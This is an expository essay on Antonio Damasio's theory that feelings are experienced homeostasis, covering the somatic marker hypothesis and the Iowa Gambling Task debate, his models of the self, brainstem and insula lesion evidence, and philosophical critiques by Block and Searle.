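# Antonio Damasio's theory that feelings are experienced homeostasis

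## Emotion in decisions: the somatic marker hypothesis of 1994

Antonio Damasio, born in Lisbon in 1944, is a neurologist and neuroscientist who directs the Brain and Creativity Institute at the University of Southern California. His theory is that feelings are how an organism experiences the regulation of its own life, and that consciousness begins with them. USC Dornsife's *Antonio Damasio* (2026), the university's profile of him, lists seven books, from *Descartes' Error* in 1994 to *Natural Intelligence & The Logic of Consciousness* in September 2026. In the first, he defends an earlier, narrower claim that people need their emotions to decide well. He based that claim on patients with brain damage whom he studied at the University of Iowa, where he worked from 1975 to 2005.

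### Homeostasis, emotion and feeling

A body stays alive only while its temperature, water, blood sugar and many other quantities remain within limits. Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps them there. The brain needs information about the body to take part in this regulation, and it gets that information through interoception, the nervous system's sensing of the body's interior. Exteroception is the sensing of the outside world, as in sight, hearing and touch.

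Damasio distinguishes between "emotion" and "feeling", which mean much the same thing in everyday English. He uses "emotion" for a set of bodily and behavioural reactions to a stimulus, which an onlooker can measure with the right instruments. He uses "feeling" for the mental experience of a state of the body, including the changes an emotion causes, which only the person having it can experience. In *Feeling Our Emotions*, a 2005 magazine interview with Lenzen, he gave the example of fear, in which the heart races, the mouth dries, the skin turns pale and the muscles contract automatically. The person feels afraid, he said, only once the brain registers these changes.

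Some researchers reject this vocabulary. Joseph LeDoux, who did influential experiments on fear in rats, would reserve the word "emotion" for subjective experience, as Vršič (2023) points out in *Body in Mind*. The disagreement is partly about words, but Damasio's usage lets him record an emotion with electrodes on a patient's skin without first determining what the patient feels.

The idea that the body reacts first and the experience follows comes from the American philosopher and psychologist William James. "We feel sorry because we cry, angry because we strike," James wrote in 1884, against the common view that the crying and striking come afterwards. Damasio adopted this idea but thought James had paid too little attention to how the brain evaluates a situation before the body reacts. He also thought the brain could sometimes bypass the body and simulate the bodily change. Dunn, Dalgleish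 and Lawrence (2006) trace this second point to a note in James's own article in their long critical review, *The somatic marker hypothesis*.

### Elliot

The patient called Elliot in *Descartes' Error* and E.V.R. in the research papers had a brain tumour. Because of it, he lost the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, on both sides, along with some neighbouring tissue. His test results were almost normal. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994), in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, report that he scored perfectly on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out an unstated sorting rule and drop it when it changes. His short-term memory and general knowledge were intact, and he solved social problems and ethical dilemmas described to him about as well as healthy people do.

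Outside the laboratory, Elliot failed to plan ahead, chose unsuitable friends and business partners, and kept making decisions against his own interest without learning from the results. Other patients with the same brain damage similarly lost money, social standing and family. *Descartes' Error* compares Elliot with Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose conduct reportedly deteriorated after an iron rod pierced his frontal lobes in 1848. The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan has since challenged Damasio's account of Gage.

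These patients showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. Because their intellect, language, memory and attention all seemed sound, Damasio (1996) reasoned in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* that the loss of emotion caused their bad decisions. This argument by elimination is weak on its own, because a single injury can cause two unrelated deficits. Damasio also needed a mechanism by which losing emotion could impair decisions.

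### How a somatic marker works

A somatic marker ("soma" is Greek for body) is a bodily reaction, learned from past outcomes, that tags an option as good or bad during a decision. For example, a man might lose his savings in a venture with a charming, careless partner. The loss produces an emotion in Damasio's sense, a change in the state of his body, such as a tight stomach and a pounding heart. According to Damasio, the man's ventromedial prefrontal cortex then records only the link between that kind of situation and that kind of bodily state. Other parts of the cortex store the facts of the episode, and the bodily state doesn't need to be stored because the body can produce it again on demand.

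Years later someone makes the man a similar offer. He recalls relevant facts and pictures how the venture might turn out. At nearly the same moment, those images activate the stored link, and the ventromedial cortex starts to reconstruct the old bodily state. It can do this by two routes. In the "body loop", it acts on the amygdala, the hypothalamus and brainstem nuclei, which change the actual body, and the somatosensory cortices (the areas that map the body, including the insula) register the change. In the "as-if body loop", it signals the somatosensory cortices directly, and they take on the pattern they would have shown had the body changed. Damasio believed that the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, and that the as-if loop may now be used more.

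Either way, the brain now holds an image of a future outcome alongside a pattern of bodily unease, which marks the outcome as bad. The man can drop that option at once and spend his reasoning on those that remain. In this account, markers assist reasoning rather than replace it, by leaving few enough options for a person to compare their benefits and drawbacks. Without markers, all the options look about equally good, and the person either deliberates endlessly or picks at random, which is roughly how Damasio's patients behaved.

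People weigh options consciously, but either loop may run without their noticing. If they do notice, they have a feeling, which works as an alarm or an incentive. Even unnoticed, the bodily state can influence the choice, for instance through the release of dopamine, a chemical that alters how other parts of the brain process information.

Damasio connects the hypothesis to homeostasis to explain why the signal should come from the body. Social and financial choices lead to reward and punishment, and so to pleasure and pain, which are part of the mechanisms that keep a body alive. He supposed that evolution first produced a system that guided animals through basic problems of survival, and that the same system later came to guide people through more abstract ones. He offered this as a plausible history and did not test it.

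A first experiment fit the mechanism. Damasio and his colleagues measured skin conductance, a rough index of bodily arousal that rises when the sweat glands become more active. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to a loud noise, so their bodies could still react. But they hardly responded to the meaning of pictures showing mutilation or social catastrophe, while healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes did respond.

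### The Iowa Gambling Task

Clinical tests did not detect the trouble that was obvious in Elliot's life, so the Iowa group designed a card game to detect it. The player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and draws cards one at a time from any of four decks that look alike, trying to finish with as much money as possible. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player does not know this beforehand. Every card pays some money, and some cards also carry a penalty.

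| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A pay $1,000 (10 × $100) and cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from deck C pay $500 (10 × $50) and cost $250, a net gain of $250. A player who drew a hundred cards only from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the whole loan. Players cannot work out these totals as they play. When the researchers asked people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, none could give the net figures.

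Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy people with six patients with ventromedial damage (four men and two women), including Elliot. The healthy players sampled all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, then switched to C and D. The patients started the same way but went back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain, several of them with poor memories, played like the healthy group, so brain damage alone did not explain the patients' choices. Elliot took the test four times over several months without improving, whereas healthy players improved with repetition.

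Greed for rewards or indifference to punishment would produce the same pattern. The group therefore tried a version with immediate punishment and delayed reward. The punishment swayed the patients more than the later reward did, and neither greed nor indifference would explain this. Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients had a "myopia" for the future, whether that future was good or bad.

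The same laboratory then looked for the marker itself. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) reports skin-conductance measurements for seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy controls. Both groups reacted after winning or losing money. After playing for a while, the healthy players also began to react in the few seconds before they drew a card, more strongly if the deck was a bad one. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

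Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) made the hypothesis famous with the experiment reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*. They tested ten healthy people and six patients, interrupting the game at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. On average, the healthy players had a hunch by about card 50 and could explain which decks were bad, and why, by about card 80. About 30 per cent of them never reached the point of explaining the game but still played well. The healthy players' anticipatory skin responses and preference for the good decks appeared before the hunch. Half of the patients could eventually explain the game correctly, but they kept choosing from the bad decks.

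The group concluded from this that conscious knowledge is not necessary for choosing well, since healthy people can do so before they know why. They also concluded that it is not sufficient, since patients can know and still choose badly. The evidence for one of these conclusions has held up much better than the evidence for the other.

### What the players knew

Tiago Maia and James McClelland, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that the questions used in 1997 had missed some of what players knew. Those players had only been asked broadly to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it, and people often leave out knowledge they hold tentatively. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group had to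 rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would keep if they could use only one from then on. They answered after the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that. The researchers also judged each choice by what that player had seen so far, since the $100 decks really are better early in the game.

With the old questions, Maia and McClelland reproduced the statistically significant results of 1997. With the new ones, most players could identify one of the best decks at every check from card 20 onward, and nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. If anything, players knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland add that the advantage the Iowa players showed before they had a hunch was not statistically significant.

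So the experiment no longer supports the first conclusion, though that conclusion has not been refuted. Maia and McClelland note that the players' reports show the knowledge was available, but not whether it drove the choices or whether some unconscious bias was also at work.

In their 2005 reply, *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues shifted their emphasis to the second conclusion. They wrote that the hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, not how much the player knows. They also distinguished awareness of a marker from awareness of the facts of the game. If skin responses merely followed from knowing which decks are bad, they argued, the patients who knew should have produced them, but those patients produced none. Dunn and colleagues regard this reply as a retreat from the laboratory's earlier emphasis on unconscious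 markers. Their criticism has some merit for the 1997 paper, whose title makes the stronger claim, but it is less fair to *Descartes' Error*, where Damasio had written only that markers may "on occasion" operate covertly.

Maia and McClelland had already answered the question about the patients, though. An injury that cuts the paths from knowledge to action and to the centres that control sweating would leave a patient who knows which choices are better but does not sweat and chooses badly. This explanation does not require a missing somatic marker, so the patients' results fit both it and Damasio's hypothesis.

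### Skin responses, habits and missing bodies

It is also unclear what the skin responses measure. In the original game, the bad decks have both the worst totals and the largest swings between gains and losses. When Tomb and colleagues gave the larger swings to the good decks in 2002, players sweated more before drawing from the good decks but still drew from them. The Iowa group answered that a marker can be positive. That is possible, but skin conductance would then be the same whether the marker favoured or opposed a choice, and some other bodily signal would have to distinguish the two. Maia and McClelland note that nobody had measured such a signal. Dunn and colleagues also cite a study of 96 students by Crone and colleagues, in which the middle third of players learned the game even though only the best third showed an anticipatory difference in skin response between decks.

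A rival explanation is that the patients failed because they had trouble breaking a habit. Decks A and B begin well, and B pays $100 again and again before its first penalty of $1,250, so players must abandon a preference that has been earning them money. Patients with ventromedial damage have difficulty doing this even in very simple tasks. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer began well, but changed nothing else, and the patients played as well as the controls. Myopia for the future would not predict that improvement. Maia and McClelland observe that it does not clearly predict failure at the original game either, because each penalty comes with the card that causes it, so a player who cared only about the next card could still learn to avoid the bad decks.

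Bechara and colleagues replied that giving up a habit requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. They also pointed out that many of their patients do excellently on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires the same kind of switch. Those results are some evidence against a pure habit account. But if the patients need a marker only to stop a rewarded habit, and manage without one when the cards come in a different order, then markers have a much smaller role than Damasio gave them in 1994, when he proposed that they guide choice under uncertainty in general.

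The most direct test is to see how people whose brains receive little information from the body play the Iowa gambling task. Dunn and colleagues reviewed studies that tried this. Six people with pure autonomic failure, a disease that abolishes the body's automatic responses such as sweating, did better than healthy controls. People with the spinal cord severed at the neck did as well as controls. Electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve, a main route from the organs to the brain, made no overall difference, though it changed the course of learning. The only group that played somewhat worse was 20 people with damaged peripheral nerves, and the Iowa laboratory had published that result just in conference abstracts.

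A defender of the hypothesis can explain each of these results. The spinal patients still had hormones and the nerves of the face, the patients with autonomic failure still had sensation from their muscles, and anyone might be using the as-if loop. The as-if explanation is weaker for autonomic failure, because brain scans of people with that disease show shrinkage in the insula and the anterior cingulate, and the loop would depend on both regions. A larger problem is that no experiment can block every bodily channel and the as-if loop as well. Dunn and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is very hard to disprove, which seems right for the version with both loops. A version with only the body loop would be testable, and these results would count against it.

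Dunn and colleagues found reasonable support for the brain regions Damasio named, since damage to the ventromedial cortex, the amygdala, or the insula and its neighbours impairs performance on the gambling task. They no longer accepted the task as sufficient evidence for the mechanism, and judged that the hypothesis needed new evidence to remain tenable. The original clinical observation, that some people reason well but have weak emotional reactions and make disastrous decisions, is separate from this dispute. However, Dunn and colleagues also cite one patient, R.M.B., who had frontal damage and largely normal emotional responses but still failed the gambling task.

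Even if the somatic marker hypothesis were entirely correct, it would explain what feelings do in a decision but very little about what a feeling is. Damasio acknowledged this in 1996, writing that his mechanism presupposes "an operative self and consciousness" and declining to discuss the basis of either. In his account, a marker can also steer a choice without the person feeling anything. If so, usefulness in decisions cannot by itself explain why some states of the body are felt.

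## Body maps, the brainstem and the self: the books of 1999 and 2010

In *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), Damasio asked how a person comes to feel anything and to know whose feeling it is, a question he had set aside in his work on decisions. His answer describes three levels of self. The protoself is the brain's continuously updated map of the body's internal state. The core self is a brief sense of being the one to whom something is happening, and it arises whenever an object changes the protoself. An "object" can be anything the brain forms an image of, such as a face, a toothache or a memory. The autobiographical self is the lasting sense of being a particular person with a past and plans, and it depends on memory.

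Before a person hears a voice, cells in the brainstem, hypothalamus and parts of the cortex are already mapping the person's heartbeat, posture and blood chemistry. Damasio calls this map the protoself, and in his 1999 account the person does not experience it.

Her auditory cortex then forms an image of the sound, and her body reacts to it. She turns her head, her breathing changes, and her face softens because she is fond of him. Damasio calls these reactions an emotion, and they alter the protoself. Other regions, including the thalamus and the cingulate cortex, receive signals about both the sound and the body. They register the state of the body before the sound, the sound itself, and the state of the body afterward. Parvizi and Damasio (2001), in *Consciousness and the brainstem*, describe core consciousness as an image of this relationship between an object and the change it causes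 in the organism. For the woman, this is a wordless sense that she is hearing something. It lasts only a moment, but it arises again with the next object she perceives.

The sound also activates memories. The voice is her brother's, he was due on Friday, and they argued at Christmas. According to Damasio, the brain treats each memory as another object, which changes the protoself slightly and produces its own pulse of core self. That is why the memories seem to be hers. Together they make up the autobiographical self, and she now knows both that someone is listening and who that person is.

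Damasio separated these levels by comparing patients. One man, whom he calls David, lost almost all memory of his own life to encephalitis and could retain new events for less than a minute, but he was alert and plainly present in conversation. During some epileptic seizures, a person walks about or drinks from a cup with a blank face and later remembers nothing. Damasio thought that David had a core self but little autobiographical self, and that the person having the seizure was awake but had neither.

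Damasio thought that a protoself alone does not make a creature conscious. According to Time magazine, he believed that even snails have one without really being conscious. This left unexplained why anyone should feel a map of the changes in the protoself if no one feels the protoself itself.

### Primordial feelings

Damasio opened *Self Comes to Mind* (2010) by writing that he had grown dissatisfied with his earlier account and wanted to start over. His new hypothesis, reproduced in Tougaw's graduate course material *Self Comes to Mind Keyterms, Methods, & Questions* (2013), was that the brain produces consciousness by generating a self within an awake mind, and that it builds this self in stages. The stages are still the protoself, the core self and the autobiographical self, but the protoself now includes feeling.

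Damasio calls these lowest feelings primordial. They "occur spontaneously and continuously whenever one is awake" (quoted in Lundh 2025, *Feeling and Knowing. Making Minds Conscious*, a review of a later book). They give a direct, wordless experience of having a living body, on a scale from pleasure to pain. In the revised account, the woman in the kitchen already feels her body, perhaps as a slight tiredness, before her brother's voice changes it.

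In 2010 Damasio argued that feeling starts in the upper brainstem. Signals from the heart, lungs and gut reach nuclei there, such as the parabrachial nucleus, before they reach the cortex. The same region sends back commands that alter breathing, heart rate and other functions, so the body and the brain's map of it continually change each other. Damasio thought this loop was so tight that the signals were more than reports about the flesh; they were "extensions of the flesh". He had stressed the cortex's role in registering the body in 1994, but he now held that the cortex elaborates feelings the brainstem has already produced.

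### Scans and strokes

Some of the evidence is older than the revised theory. In *Subcortical and cortical brain activity during the feeling of self-generated emotions*, Damasio, Grabowski, Bechara and colleagues (2000) scanned 41 healthy people with positron emission tomography, which can track blood flow in the brain. The volunteers recalled and relived episodes of sadness, happiness, anger or fear from their own lives. The researchers expected activity in regions that map or regulate the body, and they found it in the somatosensory cortices and the upper brainstem.

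These scans cannot show which region produces the feeling. Someone who relives a frightening episode may also have a racing heart, and the brainstem would be active because it helps control the heart, even if the feeling arose entirely in the cortex.

Brain damage gives stronger evidence, because it can show whether consciousness survives without a region. Parvizi and Damasio (2003), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma*, reviewed the MRI scans of 47 people with brainstem strokes. They mapped each area of damage onto scans of one reference brainstem. They then cut that brainstem and examined it under a microscope to identify which nuclei each stroke had hit.

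Nine of the 47 had been in a coma. The difference lay in the tegmentum, the core of the brainstem:

| Patients | Damage to the tegmentum |
|---|---|
| 38 without coma | none in 29; very small and on one side only in 9 |
| 9 with coma | on both sides in 7; in the pons alone in 4, in the upper pons and midbrain in 5 |

The pons is the middle section of the brainstem, and the midbrain lies above it. Damage to the upper pons was enough to cause a coma even when the midbrain was intact. The strokes that caused coma overlapped most around a cluster of nuclei that includes the parabrachial nucleus. Four of the nine patients also developed a very high temperature without any infection and died. The nuclei that regulate the body thus lie very close to those needed for consciousness. This fits Damasio's theory, although closeness does not show that one function depends on the other.

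*A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (2016) later compared 12 strokes that caused coma with 24 that did not, and narrowed the critical site to a small region in the upper pons. In healthy people, activity there rises and falls with activity in parts of the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. This second finding is less favorable to Damasio's theory, because it leaves open the possibility that the brainstem matters because of its effect on the cortex.

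### Children without most of the cortex

If the brainstem can produce feeling by itself, a person with a brainstem and almost no cortex should still feel. Children with hydranencephaly are close to this case. An injury before birth, such as a stroke, destroys most of their cerebral hemispheres, and fluid fills the space. Doctors have routinely classed these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware.

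The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker disagreed. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) cites a 1999 report in which Alan Shewmon and colleagues assessed four such children under good conditions and found them all conscious by the usual neurological criteria. Merker also joined an internet group for the children's families, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and in 2004 spent a week with five of the children, aged from ten months to five years. They smiled and laughed, cried and arched their backs, responded differently to familiar people, and preferred particular toys or tunes. Some worked switches to start a favourite toy.

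Merker argues that the scraps of cortex most of these children keep do not explain what they can do. He points out that the scraps often belong to the visual cortex and rarely to the auditory cortex, yet the children generally hear better than they see. The intact auditory pathways of the brainstem would account for that.

Merker's evidence is a good reason to reject the label "vegetative", but it is weaker evidence of feeling, partly because of Damasio's own definitions. Damasio counts smiling and crying as emotions, which need not be conscious. The children also cannot report what they experience. The blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* raises this difficulty, while accepting that they are awake, responsive and expressive. It suggests checking whether their sleep has phases like other people's dreaming and non-dreaming sleep, which would be indirect evidence at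 best. A brainstem that developed without a cortex may also have taken on work that an adult's brainstem does not do, though Merker sees no need to suppose so.

### Feeling without the insula

A. D. Craig, an American neuroanatomist, argued that feelings arise in the cortex. He traced the pathways that carry pain, temperature and other signals from the body to the back of the insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain. He proposed that the insula re-represents these signals in steps from back to front, until its front part represents all of a person's feelings at a given moment. Craig called this final representation "the sentient self". He based his case partly on scans in which the front of the insula became active when people felt pain, had their gullets stretched or saw fearful faces.

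If Craig is right, a person without either insula should feel little or nothing. Damasio, Damasio and Tranel examined a man who had lost both to encephalitis (*Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula*, 2013). They found all aspects of feeling intact, both bodily and emotional. They concluded that feeling first arises below the cortex, and that the cortex repeats it and connects it with decisions and imagination.

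Studies of other patients had similar results. *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues, 2012) describes a patient who kept most aspects of self-awareness despite damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and medial prefrontal cortex. In *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (2016), a patient who had lost much of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala still found pain distressing.

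There are very few such patients, but one clear case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can feel without an insula. These cases do not show that the brainstem is sufficient for feeling, because all the patients kept large areas of cortex, including areas that map the body. Some of those areas may have supported feeling all along or taken over after the injury. Damasio is also more cautious in *The nature of feelings* (Damasio and Carvalho, 2013), which places the basis of feeling at all levels of the nervous system, including cortical regions.

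### Does the brainstem only keep the cortex awake?

Damasio put the contrast more sharply when he told Nautilus, in *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (September 2026), that large injuries to the cortex impair consciousness, whereas damage to the brainstem "eradicates consciousness once and forever". He said that every patient he and his colleagues had studied who had completely lost consciousness had brainstem damage.

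Damasio's own data support only a narrower claim. Of the 47 people with brainstem damage in the 2003 study, 38 were not in a coma, so coma depends on damage to the tegmentum in particular, usually on both sides. The study included only people with brainstem strokes, so it could not have found comas with other causes.

A more basic objection to the inference is that coma after a brainstem stroke shows that people need the tegmentum to be conscious, but not that feeling arises there. In the late 1940s Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun discovered that stimulating parts of an animal's brainstem activates the whole cortex, and that damage there can leave the animal comatose. Neuroscientists have since accepted that a working cortex needs this activation. Even if all experience took place in the cortex, destroying the source of the activation would abolish experience as completely as Damasio describes.

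More precise mapping of strokes is unlikely to settle this. The area of greatest overlap in the 2003 study included the locus coeruleus and the upper raphe nuclei, which help regulate arousal, as well as the parabrachial nucleus, which relays signals from the organs. A single stroke can easily damage all of them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a patient with a fully aroused cortex whose brainstem no longer mapped the body. Damasio's theory implies that this person would feel nothing, while under a cortical theory of feeling, some feeling could remain.

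The effects of widespread damage to the cortex seem at first to count against Damasio. Adults who lose most of the function of both hemispheres typically enter a vegetative state. They open their eyes and have periods of wakefulness, which the brainstem controls, but show no sign of awareness. If the upper brainstem produced primordial feelings whenever a person was awake, these patients should have them.

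Merker replies that such damage also disrupts the many parts of the brainstem that normally receive signals from the cortex. Brain scans give this some support. Lutkenhoff and colleagues (2015) compared 143 patients with disorders of consciousness, including the vegetative state, with 96 healthy volunteers, and found that the patients' deeper brain structures, including the thalamus and brainstem, had also shrunk. So the vegetative state rarely combines a lost cortex with a healthy brainstem. Some of these patients may also feel something they cannot express. If so, they are not counterexamples to Damasio's theory, but this possibility makes the theory harder to test.

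Surgery gives better evidence that consciousness can survive the loss of a good deal of cortex. Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper operated on epileptic patients under local anaesthetic, and their 1954 book drew on about 750 operations. They removed large pieces of cortex while the patients went on talking, and the removals never interrupted consciousness. However, each patient still had most of the cortex. Only the cases of children with hydranencephaly bear directly on whether a person can feel with a brainstem but no cortex, and those children cannot report what they feel.

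### Block and Searle

Philosophers who reviewed *Self Comes to Mind* questioned whether the theory would explain experience even if Damasio were right about the anatomy. In the *New York Times*, Ned Block of New York University distinguished experience, such as what it is like to feel pain, from awareness of oneself as the person having it. Damasio defines consciousness as a state of mind that includes "knowledge of one's own existence" and of one's surroundings. Block objected that this definition describes self-awareness, and that a correct account of the self could still leave experience unexplained.

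John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar complaint in The New York Review of Books in 2011. He wrote that his dog Gilbert was plainly conscious, but asked in what sense Gilbert knew of his own existence. Searle also disagreed with Damasio about dreams. Damasio made wakefulness a condition of consciousness and called dreams a partial exception, but Searle thought they were a complete exception because dreamers have experiences while asleep.

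The novelist Siri Hustvedt defended Damasio against Block by pointing out that the self in Damasio's theory has several layers. This is a fair but partial answer. The core self requires no reflection, and a dog or a baby could have one. Primordial feelings require even less, and they are experiences by any definition.

But that defence raises Searle's main objection. Damasio says that a mind becomes conscious when the brain adds a self to it. Searle asked whether that self is already conscious. If it isn't, Damasio hasn't explained why adding it to an unconscious mind should produce experience. If it is, his explanation is circular, because it uses consciousness to explain consciousness. Searle thought the text committed Damasio to the circular version, because the protoself consists partly of feelings and Damasio calls qualia (the felt qualities of experience) "the grounding for the proto-self".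 *The self and conscious experience* (2024) similarly criticises Damasio for tying the self to experience without fully explaining what experience contributes to making the self.

Searle also doubted that the brain's maps are mental. The image on the retina, for example, is a map of the outside world, but nobody experiences it. He asked what makes some patterns of neural activity part of a mind when others only help to produce one. Damasio derived consciousness from the self, but Searle thought the sense of self was a product of consciousness, which is why people can lose their sense of self in some illnesses and remain conscious.

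Searle thanks Damasio for an e-mail exchange about how to interpret the book, but Damasio does not seem to have published a reply to either review. In the 2026 interview he still used the kind of definition the reviewers attacked, saying, "Consciousness is about knowing that you are an individual."

Damasio could escape the circle by dropping the claim that the self produces all experience. Feeling would then come from the exchange between body and brainstem, and the self would make existing feelings belong to someone. Much of the 2010 book is compatible with this reading. But the exchange alone would then have to account for feeling, and in 2010 Damasio had said little about why regulating a body in this way should feel like anything.

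## Feelings as experienced homeostasis: the books of 2018, 2021 and 2026

In his later work, Damasio starts from homeostatic feelings, such as hunger, thirst, pain and well-being, which reflect how well the regulation of life is going. They are largely the feelings he called primordial in 2010. He now holds that they are conscious from the start, with nothing added. In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (2024), he and his wife, the neuroscientist Hanna Damasio, call them "the *inaugural* events of consciousness itself".

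On this account, a thirsty animal is already conscious, because thirst is an experience. The thirst is unpleasant, which gives the animal a reason to look for water. The thirst also belongs to one particular body, and Damasio writes in his 2026 book that such feelings "unequivocally point to an owner" (quoted in Cooperman 2026, *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard*). If the animal then sees a river, its brain combines the sight with the thirst, and the river appears from the point of view of the thirsty body. The Damasios think the self probably began this way. In this version of the theory, feeling comes first and produces the self, which removes the circularity Searle objected to.

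In 1999 Damasio wrote that there was no evidence "that we are conscious of *all* our feelings", because people often realise that they have been anxious for some time. But in 2021 he wrote that "*all* feelings are conscious". Lundh points out the conflict and suggests that having a feeling may differ from reflecting on it. This distinction would reconcile the statements, but "all feelings are conscious" would then mean only that feelings are felt, which is true by definition.

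### Flourishing and culture

*The Strange Order of Things* (2018) widens the idea of homeostasis beyond the common comparison with a thermostat, which returns a room to a set temperature. Damasio argues that living things not only return to balance but also store surplus energy, grow and reproduce, and so regulate themselves toward a range in which they can flourish. Pain and hunger accompany departures from that range, and well-being accompanies life within it.

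Damasio then applies the idea to culture, arguing that pain and grief moved people to invent medicine, moral rules, religious consolation and government, and that their feelings afterwards helped them judge whether these inventions worked. The 2026 book also treats religion, politics and markets as forms of homeostasis.

This plausibly explains why people invent such things, but it is less convincing as an account of how institutions work. A body can measure its blood sugar and keep it within limits, but a market or a church has no agreed equivalent, and a policy that relieves one group may hurt another. When Nautilus asked Damasio why these institutions seem to be failing at homeostasis, he replied that people interpret behaviour differently and that consciousness lets them act well or badly. He did not name anything that the institutions regulate. His theory of consciousness does not depend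 on this extension, however.

### Being, feeling and knowing

*Feeling and Knowing* (2021) arranges the theory as "three distinct and consecutive evolutionary stages", all of which are present at once in humans: being, feeling and knowing. In the being stage, cells sense and respond to their surroundings without a mind, as they have for about 3.8 billion years. Feeling became possible when nervous systems appeared, roughly 500 million years ago, and animals began to experience their own internal state. In the knowing stage, an animal also has memories and images of the world, and experiences them as its own.

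Damasio also withdrew the term "extended consciousness". In his earlier books, it meant consciousness that takes in a person's past and future, in contrast to core consciousness. He now thinks that only the mind is extended. Remembering a whole life requires more images than hearing a noise does, but the same mechanism makes the images conscious in both cases.

Lundh found no clear explanation of how that mechanism gives experiences an owner. Damasio writes that homeostatic feelings identify the mind with the body, with no reasoning needed, but this restates the result without explaining it. The stages are also hard to reconcile with the claim that all feelings are conscious, because he links feeling to the second stage and consciousness to the third.

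Damasio is firmer about what lies outside consciousness. A bacterium uses molecules in its membrane to detect a chemical, then moves toward or away from it. Damasio calls this detection sensing, and he calls the behaviour intelligent because it keeps the bacterium alive. He also credits plants with sensing and intelligent responses, and even allows viruses a fraction of this intelligence, though he does not consider them alive. But Damasio and Damasio argue that an organism without a nervous system cannot form a map or image of its own condition, so it cannot experience that condition, and its knowledge remains "covert", or hidden from the organism itself.

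Damasio told Nautilus that all mammals and birds are conscious, as are fish and probably most reptiles. Cooperman reports that he also includes bumblebees.

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the cell biologist František Baluška hold that every living cell is conscious because of processes in its excitable membrane. Damasio and Damasio reply that nothing in this proposal would produce the images that feeling requires. Anaesthetics complicate the dispute, because they suspend sensing in bacteria and plants as well as consciousness in people. Lundh asks whether the mechanisms might be similar. Damasio answers that anaesthetics disable basic functions on which human consciousness depends. This is a fair reply, since a drug that stops the heart also ends consciousness, but that doesn't show that the heart is conscious.

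Still, Damasio assumes that experience requires images of the body, and Reber and Baluška do not accept that premise. Damasio also traces feeling to an unusually close mixing of nerve signals with the body's chemistry. In a bacterium, sensing and body chemistry are even less separate, so mixing alone cannot be enough for feeling, and the brain's maps must also contribute something.

### Nerves open to the body

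Damasio told Nautilus in 2026 that his account had changed mainly in "the clarity that I have over the mechanism". The neuroscientist David Eagleman, whose review appeared as Infobae's *El neurocientífico que desafió a Descartes* (2026), describes the new book as dividing the mind into a perceptual mind, a reflective and linguistic mind, and a feeling mind that constantly marks events in the other two as positive, neutral or negative. Cooperman quotes Damasio's definition of intelligence as "the efficiency with which we pair feelings with thoughts and memory".

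The proposed physical basis for this division is a difference between nerve fibres. Damasio and Gil Carvalho first argued in 2013 that this difference is important, and *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument.

A neuron sends signals along a fibre called an axon. Many axons have a fatty sheath, myelin, which speeds up the signal and shields it from outside influence. The signal is an all-or-nothing electrical spike that usually passes to the next neuron at a specialised junction called a synapse. Singer and Damasio compare this signalling to digital processing and associate it with sight, hearing, language and reasoning.

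Unmyelinated fibres are slower and more exposed. Chemicals around them can shift their voltage slightly, without causing a spike, and the shift may still alter how much of a signalling chemical the fibre releases. Singer and Damasio call such signals analogue because they vary by degree. They think analogue signals suit interoception, which must track gradual changes in the body over minutes or hours.

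Singer and Damasio use the vagus nerve as their main example. About 80 per cent of its fibres carry signals from the organs toward the brain. By a separate count, about 80 per cent of its fibres in mammals are unmyelinated, and the rest have only a thin myelin sheath. The fibres lie in tight bundles, where Singer and Damasio expect two kinds of signalling that bypass synapses.

In volume transmission, a chemical spreads through the fluid around cells and acts on any cell that has the right receptors. Some chemicals travel much further, in the blood or in the fluid around the brain. Recordings have confirmed that serotonin, acetylcholine, ATP (a molecule that cells use for energy) and a few other substances act in the vagus nerve. Singer and Damasio acknowledge that few studies have characterised the molecules involved, and that researchers still need to determine how far these molecules spread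 and how long they last.

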